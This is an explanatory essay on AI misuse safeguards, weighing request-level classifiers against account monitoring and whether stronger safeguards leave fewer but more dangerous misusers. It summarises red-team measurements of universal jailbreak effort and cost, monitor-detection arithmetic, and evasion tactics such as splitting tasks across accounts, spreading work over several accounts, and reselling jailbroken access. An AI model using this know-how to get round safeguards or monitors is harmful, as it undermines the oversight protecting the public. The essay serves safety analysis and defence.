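# Do Stronger AI Safeguards Leave Fewer but More Dangerous Misusers, and Does That Make Account Monitoring Work Better?

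## The two kinds of safeguard and the claim that connects them

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer AI models to the public over the internet, and some users try to do harm with them by writing scam emails, building malicious software or planning attacks. This is misuse, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The definition excludes accidents and incompetence.

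A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to prevent misuse of a model. Some safeguards act on individual requests by blocking a harmful question or the answer to it. Others act on accounts. Software and staff review what a user does over time, and the company can respond with anything from a warning to a call to the police.

Blocking and account monitoring may make each other more useful. As blocking gets stronger, the argument goes, casual misusers give up, and the few who carry on are capable people whom the developer can watch one by one.

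Both kinds of safeguard depend on the model running on the developer's machines. Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse* that someone who downloads a model can often switch off its filters by changing a few lines of code. There is also no account for the developer to ban.

### From a typed request to a referral

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of safeguard layers for an imaginary developer. Real companies' safeguards look much like these, though the details vary.

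Suppose someone asks for instructions for making an illegal weapon. Before the main model answers, an input classifier checks the request. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. If the request gets through, it reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to decline harmful requests, using sample answers and scores from people or other models. This is called refusal training. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the question and answer together and can withhold the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another kind of classifier, which monitors the model's internal activity and can cut off an unsafe answer midway.

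A conversation can continue after a safeguard blocks a request. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggers its biology classifier, Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answers instead.

The developer of a classifier decides where to set the boundary between requests it blocks and requests it allows. Anthropic's 2026 description of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign uses such as debugging. Dual-use requests can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sets the boundary so that the classifier also blocks some harmless requests. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

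Widening the margin is one way of hardening request-level safeguards, or making them harder to get past. Another is to block jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The most valuable kind for an attacker is a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets harmful answers to most requests in a domain. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper pays rewards for jailbreaks, buys them on black markets when the price drops to what an amateur could afford, and retrains its models against them every 24 hours.

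Each block also leaves a record, and account monitoring starts from those records. In the same scheme, a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the incidents are serious enough, a human reviewer reads them and reports the user to the authorities.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar process in a working service. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account. Trained reviewers then read the material in context, including the user's earlier behaviour, and either dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer investigation. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI also tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. The company notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic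 has a team that investigates what particular actors were doing in serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team also tries to identify them where the evidence allows.

The two kinds of safeguard also affect each other, so a person's past behavior can determine whether a new request goes through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that accounts the company has assessed as higher risk get a stricter version of the model, which refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* mentions more sensitive filters for people who repeatedly break the rules, which the company removes after a period with few or no violations.

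### One email and three hundred

A spear-phishing email targets one person, seems to come from someone that person trusts, and tries to get a password or another secret from them. But a request for a friendly note asking a named accountant to look over an attached invoice, read alone, looks like ordinary office mail. Anderljung and Hazell argue that a model can hardly tell marketing emails from phishing, and that a filter strict enough to stop the phishing would interfere with legitimate work.

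Now suppose the same account asks for three hundred of these notes in a week, each to an accountant at a different firm and signed with the name of that firm's director. The account is now more suspicious, even though no single note is. Anderljung and Hazell propose logging suspicious requests and investigating or restricting the users who keep making them.

Account-level monitoring judges an account by its activity over many conversations instead of one request at a time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives automated influence operations as an example of behaviour that may look like a violation "only in aggregate". Checking requests one at a time misses more when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that filters and refusals suit misuse that takes the form of a single harmful request, and do far less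 when the harm builds up over a long sequence of actions. But a single request for weapon instructions is serious enough that a developer who waited for a pattern might act too late.

A second advantage of watching accounts is that when misuse takes many requests, a monitor can miss most of them and still catch most misusers. Greenblatt (2024), in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, supposes that building a biological weapon with a model's help takes 100 requests, and that a monitor has a 5 percent chance of catching each one. The chance that it misses all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent, so it would catch about 99.4 percent of such people before they finished.

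The result depends heavily on these assumptions. The calculation treats each request as an independent chance of being caught, but someone with a reliable way past the monitor gets past it every time, and Greenblatt accepts that the scheme would fail against such a person. The calculation also assumes that causing harm takes many requests. If thirty were enough, the same monitor would catch 79 percent of people, and if one were enough, it would catch 5 percent. Greenblatt also worries that with more than 200 people trying, one of them may well evade the monitor by chance. The number of people who try therefore matters as well as the quality of the monitor, and hardening is supposed to reduce that number.

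### The claim in four links

Stated in full, the claim is a chain. Any link can be true or false on its own.

1. Hardening drives off casual misusers, people who will try to misuse a model but will spend little time or money on it.
2. The people who remain are more dangerous than the people who left.
3. The people who remain are easier to detect.
4. Following them individually is worth the cost.

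The claim that casual misusers give up could be wrong, though it seems the most secure part of the argument. If one skilled person publishes a jailbreak and everyone else copies it, the harder safeguards add almost no work for the copiers. The claim could also be true for one company without helping the public, if the people it turns away take their requests to another model. This is called displacement, which means that misuse moves to another model, provider or method after a block.

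Stronger safeguards can raise the average danger of the remaining misusers without making any of them more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 990 of 1,000 misusers would each do one unit of harm and the other ten would each do a thousand. If hardening drives off 950 of the 990, the same ten dangerous people go from 1 percent of the group to 20 percent. The developer then has 95 percent fewer misusers but can expect only about 9 percent less harm. Hardening also might not raise the average at all. Perhaps the dangerous people leave first, because they have other ways of getting what they want, and those who stay are merely stubborn.

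Detection is where I would expect most trouble, if only because the reasons for optimism and for pessimism come from the same facts.

A determined misuser is someone who keeps trying after being blocked, whatever their technical skill. Their failed attempts may be easier to notice once casual misusers have left, but a careful person leaves less evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that people can get round some classifiers by breaking a malicious task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Innocent users may also outnumber misusers of every kind so heavily that the departure of the casual ones barely reduces the number of users to monitor.

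The Frontier Model Forum calls human review slow and difficult to scale. Human review also exposes private conversations to company staff. Its benefit to the developer depends on whether a banned person stays away or comes back under another name.

Outsiders cannot easily look up the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

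### What "sophisticated" can mean

People who discuss the claim often call the remaining misusers "sophisticated". The word covers at least five properties, and a person can have any of them without the rest.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks distinguishes two kinds of skill, expertise in the harmful field (here, hacking) and expertise in handling language models. A person may have either without the other. For example, a teenager who is very good at jailbreaks may not know how to use the answers.

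Misusers also differ in how much money they have. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They treat persistence separately, as the time a person is willing to put in, and count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. A single scale from casual to sophisticated can't describe this novice, who is unskilled and has fairly little money but is very determined.

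A developer cannot judge a user's intent from persistence alone. A professional who tests a client's network for weaknesses makes much the same requests as an attacker, and may also try again after every refusal. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization.

Capacity for harm need not increase with skill. Greenblatt describes would-be bioterrorists as a small team without top expertise, who would get stuck without help but might need only hundreds of requests to cause a catastrophe. Cybercriminals, by contrast, are already skilled, and thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay. A model mostly makes their work cheaper, so by Greenblatt's rough figures, keeping the damage below $100 million might mean limiting them to fewer than 100,000 requests. The less skilled group is more dangerous per request because it gets more uplift, which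 is the additional harm a person can do with the model's help.

People still often rank all misusers on a single scale of capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty ways of governing deployed AI systems against hostile users at three levels of capability. It judges thirteen adequate at the lowest level, six at the middle and three at the top, where it places intelligence services and sophisticated criminal networks. This is a reasonable way to rate defences against well-resourced opponents, but it does not show a developer where to place a poor, unskilled and very patient person who wants to kill a great many people.

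Here, sophistication means technical skill and operational care, the habit of covering one's tracks. It is separate from determination and capacity for harm. The argument has a weakness because its steps depend on different traits. Hardening selects for people who persist or are good at jailbreaks, but danger depends on intent and capacity for harm, and ease of detection depends largely on operational care. An argument that hardening leaves "sophisticated" misusers may therefore show only that the remaining misusers are patient.

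### Where a developer should put its effort

Developers have limited staff and computing power, and their customers have limited patience, so developers have to choose among safeguards. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, which Anderljung and Hazell wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a "Misuse Chain" with three stages at which someone can step in. The first is capabilities, when a person gets the means to do harm. The second is the harm itself, which others can limit. The third is the response, when the person faces consequences and victims get some remedy. The paper uses the example of pornographic deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. A developer can stop its image model from producing sexual images, social media companies can find such images and keep them from spreading, and the makers can lose their access and face the courts.

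Blocking requests belongs to the first stage. Account measures fall at different stages, since restricting an account takes away capabilities, while banning or referring a user after the fact is a response. The stage matters because of what Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Earlier measures tend to be blunter and to hinder more good uses, because whoever applies them knows less about what the user will do. Anderljung and Hazell prefer later measures where they are enough, and accept restrictions on capabilities where the possible harm is severe or later measures work badly. They also think filters can become more precise by considering a user's behaviour across many outputs, which is an argument for combining the two kinds of safeguard.

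Anderljung and Hazell put the tradeoff as the product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of good uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the good uses)

The higher the product, the stronger the case for stepping in. Hardening has two opposing effects on the Value Ratio, because it lowers the number of misuses but, if the claim is right, raises the average harm of those that remain. With the invented thousand misusers above, the two effects nearly cancel out. The case for further measures would be almost as strong after the casual misusers had gone, but it would be based on only ten people. A still wider safety margin aimed at those ten would affect every customer, while investigators can concentrate on a few accounts.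 The choice between them depends on the Targetedness Ratio, and so on whether anyone can identify the ten.

If investigators can tell the dangerous few from ordinary customers, it makes sense for a developer to strengthen its safeguards first and then hire investigators. If they can't, more investigators will find little, and the money would be better spent on improving classifiers or on trusted access, which reserves sensitive capabilities for vetted users. If casual misusers never leave, reviewers will spend their time on trivial cases. And if casual misusers have only moved to a competitor, a drop in misuse in the developer's logs is very little evidence that the public is safer.

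## How much harder safeguards have made misuse

The argument's first assumption is that stronger safeguards make misuse noticeably more work. Some researchers measure that work by timing experts as they look for a way past a model's safeguards, and others by adding up the fees for an automated search. Neither method measures the work of copying a jailbreak that someone else has found.

### Expert hours

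The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards by red-teaming, in which its staff try to get answers the developer has forbidden. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two of these tests, on leading models released six months apart. In each test, experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to help with biological misuse. This took ten minutes on the earlier model, because a publicly known weakness worked. On the later model, the experts had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

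The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once the experts had them, which makes the comparison fairer. But the comparison covers only two models and one domain, biology, which is among those that developers defend most heavily. Seven hours is also only a day's work for a professional. AISI expects a novice would need far longer, though the tests timed only experts.

The later model's safeguards still failed eventually. AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and the answers obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

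Safeguards are much weaker in other domains than in biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reported that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards also vary by company. AISI found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others resisted specialists for many hours.

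AISI found that models' capability was barely related to how hard they were to trick. It compared their scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that safeguards improve mostly because developers put effort into them. If so, a 40-fold rise in one domain is little reason to expect similar progress in domains where developers have put in less effort.

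AISI's later results suggest that at least one company's cybersecurity safeguards had become hard to bypass by 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

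Future measurements may be harder to get. Reports in September suggested that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of how hard safeguards are to break. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker's main expense when using software to find jailbreaks is the fees for running it.

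### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the difficulty of misuse in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compares flagship models from four companies.

The team began with 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities. Software combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The team then tried the candidates on 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

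An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half the harmful details on a checklist. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the requests in at least one domain. Running every candidate jailbreak on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per domain and dropped those that failed on more than half.

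| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (at least about $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (at least about $14,200) |

The $58 is a simple average, the money spent on testing Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It implies total spending of about $3,700. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and doesn't know in advance which candidate will work, so Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate:

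cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

This attacker tests each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, discards the weak ones and tries the rest on about a hundred requests before relying on them. The estimated cost rises if the successful jailbreaks are near copies of each other, because there are then fewer separate weaknesses to find. Outside biology, the estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay several times as much. When Timm and colleagues varied the other assumptions, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

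The $14,200 figure comes from a statistical argument because nobody found a working jailbreak whose cost could be measured. If 3 in every 1,000 possible candidates worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 5 percent of the time. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true share is no higher than 3 in 1,000, and at that share the search would cost $14,200. If working jailbreaks are rarer, the search would cost more, and if none exist, this kind of search will never succeed.

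All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they include the fees for using the model but not the labour of building the tools. Clymer and colleagues' novice, with a budget of $30,000, could afford even the $14,200 price but would first have to write the software.

A more skilled attacker might also do much better than random search. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack according to how the model responds, including AISI's automated technique, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Such methods are often the strongest against well-defended models. In tests of GPT-5.5, for example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among 1,500 candidates, though AISI's experts had taken six hours to find one that spring. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain some of the difference.

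The automated scoring also made errors. People who checked a sample of 600 answers found that it had missed about 24 percent of the real successes and counted about 2 percent of the failures as successes. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. These problems could change the number of jailbreaks found, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between hundreds and none.

In the paper's results, random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, including the two weak ones. This contradicts FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested. The result fits AISI's finding that safeguards have improved most in biology.

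The results also depend on the date of the test. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US government directive, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic announced the model's return on June 30 with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its safeguards had just been updated when it resisted all 1,500 candidates.

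### Adding classifiers to refusal training

The strongest models in these tests all had safeguards beyond refusal training. A model with only refusal training has to judge the same text that an attacker wrote to mislead it, and if the trick works, no other safeguard can block the answer. A classifier adds a second check, which its developer can retrain without changing the main model.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), were an early version of this approach. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about which content is harmful or acceptable, which Anthropic uses to generate artificial training examples for the classifiers. The original design used one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's answer alone. Anthropic deployed such classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI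 released ChatGPT Agent with several layers of safeguards two months later. AISI lists Anthropic's classifiers among the additions that led to the progress in biology.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version took 23 percent more computing to run and refused 0.38 percent of requests in live traffic, or about one in 260. Nearly all of those requests presumably came from people doing nothing wrong, because misuse is rare.

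Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, then rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the pair of classifiers with one that follows the whole exchange, so it could judge an answer in light of the question. This was harder to get past but needed 50 percent more computing. Next they added a classifier in front that used less computing, checked all traffic and passed only about 10 percent of it to the better one.

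In the last step, a linear probe, which is a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity, replaced the lightweight classifier. The model already produces this activity when it writes an answer, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the full classifier, and the system combined the two scores to make its decision.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live requests refused |
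|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

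The new design accounts for only part of the drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, because the version of the original design in the table already refused just 0.073 percent. The larger gain is in the cost of running the classifier, which fell by more than 96 percent. That gives companies much less reason to leave it off.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker because the counts are so small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would still produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. Red-teaming time also suggests that the final system is stronger, since red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against the original design, after an average of 27 hours each, and none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But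 this result calls for caution, because the paid participants also found no universal jailbreak against the system with two ordinary classifiers, while experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent on a set of hard science questions in normal use, but only 32.3 and 49 percent under two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers. Developers can't count on this effect, however. AISI's jailbreaks preserved most of the models' accuracy, and Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

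Developers also search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip, to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It also reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, fixes the weakness and tests again. The measurements above don't show how this affects an attacker over time. If a jailbreak that took seven hours to find stops working after a week, the attacker has to put in those hours again, and to keep doing so after each fix.

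### Gaps in coverage

A classifier makes misuse harder only in the areas it covers. AISI points out that developers may design one for a single category of harm and leave the others much more exposed. Categories with few innocent uses are easier to defend, because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate users. AISI also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a defended category.

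Two research programmes that Anthropic found on its own service are examples of such a gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one in which a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals and a system for designing improved versions. The stated aim was to develop medicines such as painkillers and antidepressants. But the catalogue also included starting points for compounds that paralyse, and some of the toxins they derive from are under export controls because they could be used as incapacitating weapons. The work was part of a state-supported programme.

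In the other case, the researcher used Claude to redesign a range of toxins by computer, also for a national programme and with mostly medical goals. The work included a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. The researcher also used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of the bacterial toxin and the viral protein vague.

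Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through, which Anthropic says was "by design". It built the classifier to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known biological weapons capable of catastrophe. The two researchers were trained scientists working on new compounds, so neither they nor their work was what the classifier was built to block. Anthropic does not claim that either meant harm. It banned both accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service.

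In a third case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The project aimed to learn which viral genes disable part of the immune system, and to confirm that removing one of them weakens the virus. The classifiers did not block it because the stated goal was a weaker virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would also help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable immune defenses.

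Some skilled users may remain on a service after hardening because the safeguards rarely affect them. The first link in the argument assumes instead that they remain because they can get past the safeguards. The two toxin researchers hardly had to get past anything, because Anthropic had aimed its classifier at people with much less knowledge.

Developers can respond by extending safeguards to more topics. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with blocks on a much wider range of dual-use biology, and it recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. None of the biological misuse cases it has published involved Fable 5. But wider coverage heavily burdens legitimate scientists. Even in Cunningham and colleagues' efficient system, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did. An average refusal rate across all traffic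 doesn't reveal this burden, because most people never ask about biology.

Anthropic doubts that any boundary would solve the problem. In highly technical work, a classifier can't reliably detect the user's intent, so it will either block useful research or let some dangerous research through. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

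The 40-fold rise in expert time and the $14,200 estimate both apply to requests that developers were trying to block. Stronger safeguards add almost no difficulty to other requests. They also create no record of blocked requests in those cases, so account monitors need another reason to look at the user.

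## Who gives up when misuse becomes harder

A safeguard that takes seven hours to get past stops everyone who would give up sooner. How many people that is depends on how much time real misusers are willing to spend, which red-team tests can't measure because red-teamers are paid to keep going.

Clymer and colleagues built a mathematical model that uses red-team hours and an estimate of people's patience to calculate expected harm. It covers only novices who make a serious attempt at large-scale harm, so it would have to be extended to cover casual misusers.

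### From hours of work to expected harm

The model starts with a time-cost curve, p(t), which gives a person's chance of succeeding after spending time t on the project. Experts on the threat draw one curve for a world without the AI assistant. They use tests of the assistant's abilities to draw a second curve for a world where it has no safeguards. With that assistant, people should reach the same chance of success sooner.

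The model also needs a distribution of willingness to pay, f(t), where the payment is time. It describes how many people would stop after three weeks, after two months, and so on. If there are *a* attempts per year and each success does *D* damage on average, the expected damage per year is:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, evidently a misprint.)

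Safeguards count as extra time. For a fixed set of harmful requests, the developer records how many answers each red-teamer has obtained after a given amount of work. These records produce the safeguard evasion cost curve. From it the developer estimates E(r), the total time a person spends on getting past the safeguards to obtain r answers. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would make Q useful requests a day. The first r requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, and at the end of that time the novice has made the same progress:

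p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 novices a year attempt something that takes 100 requests, at five requests a day. Only those who finish can succeed, and each has a 10 percent chance. Without safeguards, the work takes 20 days. If 40 percent of the novices would spend that long, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.8 a year. If safeguards add 30 days and only 10 percent of the novices would spend 50 days, the expected number falls to 0.2. If it would be 0.04 without AI, the assistant's uplift is 0.76 successes a year without safeguards and 0.16 with them. At $100 million of damage per success, that is $76 million and $16 million in expected annual damage.

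Bans also add time. Clymer and colleagues propose testing them separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use. If a new account takes three days and the novice in the example needs four, the total rises from 50 days to 62. In this model, a ban therefore has the same effect as a harder jailbreak, and a patient enough person can get past both.

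Clymer and colleagues try to err on the side of overestimating risk. For example, their red-teamers are more skilled than the average novice and can start with whichever requests are easiest. They still call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

The model also leaves out much of what hardening is supposed to do. It counts only attempts that last more than two weeks, which excludes anyone who gives up after an afternoon. It also fixes the number of attempts per year, so stronger safeguards can't deter anyone from starting. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead treats the number of attackers and the number of attempts as separate risk factors, alongside the chance of success and the damage per attack. In its nine tentative models of cyberattacks, all four factors contributed to the risk that AI added, and none was the main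 one. AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. If the number of people who try matters that much, a model that holds it fixed could miss a large part of the benefit of hardening.

### Casual and determined misusers together

To see who remains, suppose there are N_c casual misusers and N_d determined ones. Let S(c) be the share of a group willing to pay a cost of c hours. The determined share of those who still try is then:

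Determined share = N_d S_d(c) / (N_d S_d(c) + N_c S_c(c))

In another invented example, 1,000 casual misusers are willing to spend an average of one hour each, and ten determined ones an average of 40. The example assumes that these times follow an exponential distribution in both groups, which means that a constant fraction of each group's remaining members gives up every hour. Among the casual misusers, that fraction is about 63 percent.

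Suppose the time needed to get past the safeguards rises from about 10 minutes to seven hours, roughly the change AISI measured for experts attacking biology safeguards. Fewer than one of the 1,000 casual misusers would be expected to remain, along with eight of the ten determined ones. Determined misusers would then make up about 90 percent of those remaining, up from about 1 percent.

This result depends heavily on the exponential distribution. Casual misusers might instead follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, in which most give up very quickly but a few keep going for a very long time. With a minimum of 0.1 hours and an exponent of 1, doubling the time misuse takes halves the number who remain.

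| Casual misusers' willingness | Cost | Casual misusers left | Determined misusers left | Determined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.17 hours | 844 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Exponential | 7 hours | 0.9 | 8.4 | 90% |
| Pareto | 0.17 hours | 588 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Pareto | 7 hours | 14 | 8.4 | 37% |

In the Pareto version, half of the casual misusers won't spend more than 12 minutes, compared with 42 minutes in the exponential version, but the few stubborn ones still outnumber the determined group at seven hours. Strengthening the safeguards further raises the determined share to a peak of about 60 percent, when misuse takes 40 hours. Beyond that the share falls, because the determined misusers give up at a faster rate than the remaining casual ones. A developer who knew only the average or typical patience of its misusers couldn't tell which of these outcomes to expect.

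The formula also counts only people willing to spend as long as it takes to get through. Someone who quits after an hour still spends that hour sending requests, many of which the safeguards block. In the exponential example where getting through takes seven hours, the casual misusers would spend about 1,000 hours in total before giving up or getting through, and the determined ones about 64. Determined people would make up 90 percent of those who get through but account for only 6 percent of the hours spent trying. The logs would show fewer attempts only if casual misusers learned that it wasn't worth starting.

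Patience is also the only trait in the formula, so a higher determined share need not mean a more dangerous group.

### When one person does the work for everyone

The seven hours is the time it takes to find a jailbreak. Copying one from a web forum might take ten minutes (0.17 hours). If one of the eight determined people who get through publishes the method and everyone sees it, the time needed drops back to ten minutes and the determined share to about 1 percent.

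Even if only one in ten people in each group sees the post, and the rest still face seven hours of work, about 85 casual misusers remain, nearly all of them copiers. The determined share is then about 9 percent instead of 90.

The person who publishes the jailbreak may not be a misuser. Clymer and colleagues expect that some of the many people who can use a released model will look for jailbreaks and share them without meaning any harm. To see how much time a developer would have to react, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer who responded within one month would be in time.

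That delay exists because the novices in the simulation need weeks or months to do any damage. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak's release doesn't lead to more attempts. Neither condition fits casual misuse. Someone who wants help with a scam email needs a working jailbreak for only a few minutes, and news of an easy method would bring such people back. To keep them away, a developer would have to fix published jailbreaks within hours or days.

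A cheap tool can have the same effect as a published method, because one skilled person builds it and many unskilled people use it. This has already happened with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes websites that sell these attacks by subscription. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and about $20 buys unlimited use. The customers include teenagers who disrupt online exams at school and gamers who knock their opponents offline.

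Making attacks harder for these customers means closing the services, and police have found it hard to keep them closed. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to the largest services. Over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, and attacks worldwide stayed lower for about six weeks at most. A seller could offer jailbroken access to an AI model in the same way. The seller would have to get around each new safeguard, while customers would notice at most a higher price.

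### What people do when they meet a warning

Studies of people who search for sexual images of children partly test the two-group model. Many websites block these searches and show a warning. The studies can show whether most people stop at a small obstacle and whether those who continue are harder to stop. A warning takes seconds to get past, so the studies can't show who would give up after seven hours.

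The clearest evidence that warnings deter people comes from randomised trials on honeypots, fake websites that researchers set up to observe behaviour. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, studied 419 people who clicked on an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, a legal stand-in for abuse material. Of those who went straight to the site's entrance page, 27 percent turned back, compared with 38 to 52 percent of those who first saw one of four warnings. The most effective warning said that the material might be illegal.

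A second trial used a site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, report that 60 percent of men who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 43 percent of those who saw a written warning and 38 percent of those who saw one with an animation.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews crime prevention programmes, rates such warnings as effective based on these two trials. But each group compared had only about 100 to 180 people. The researchers also recruited young Australian men through social media advertisements for a fitness website, so most participants probably hadn't set out to find this material. Many of these relatively casual users still clicked through.

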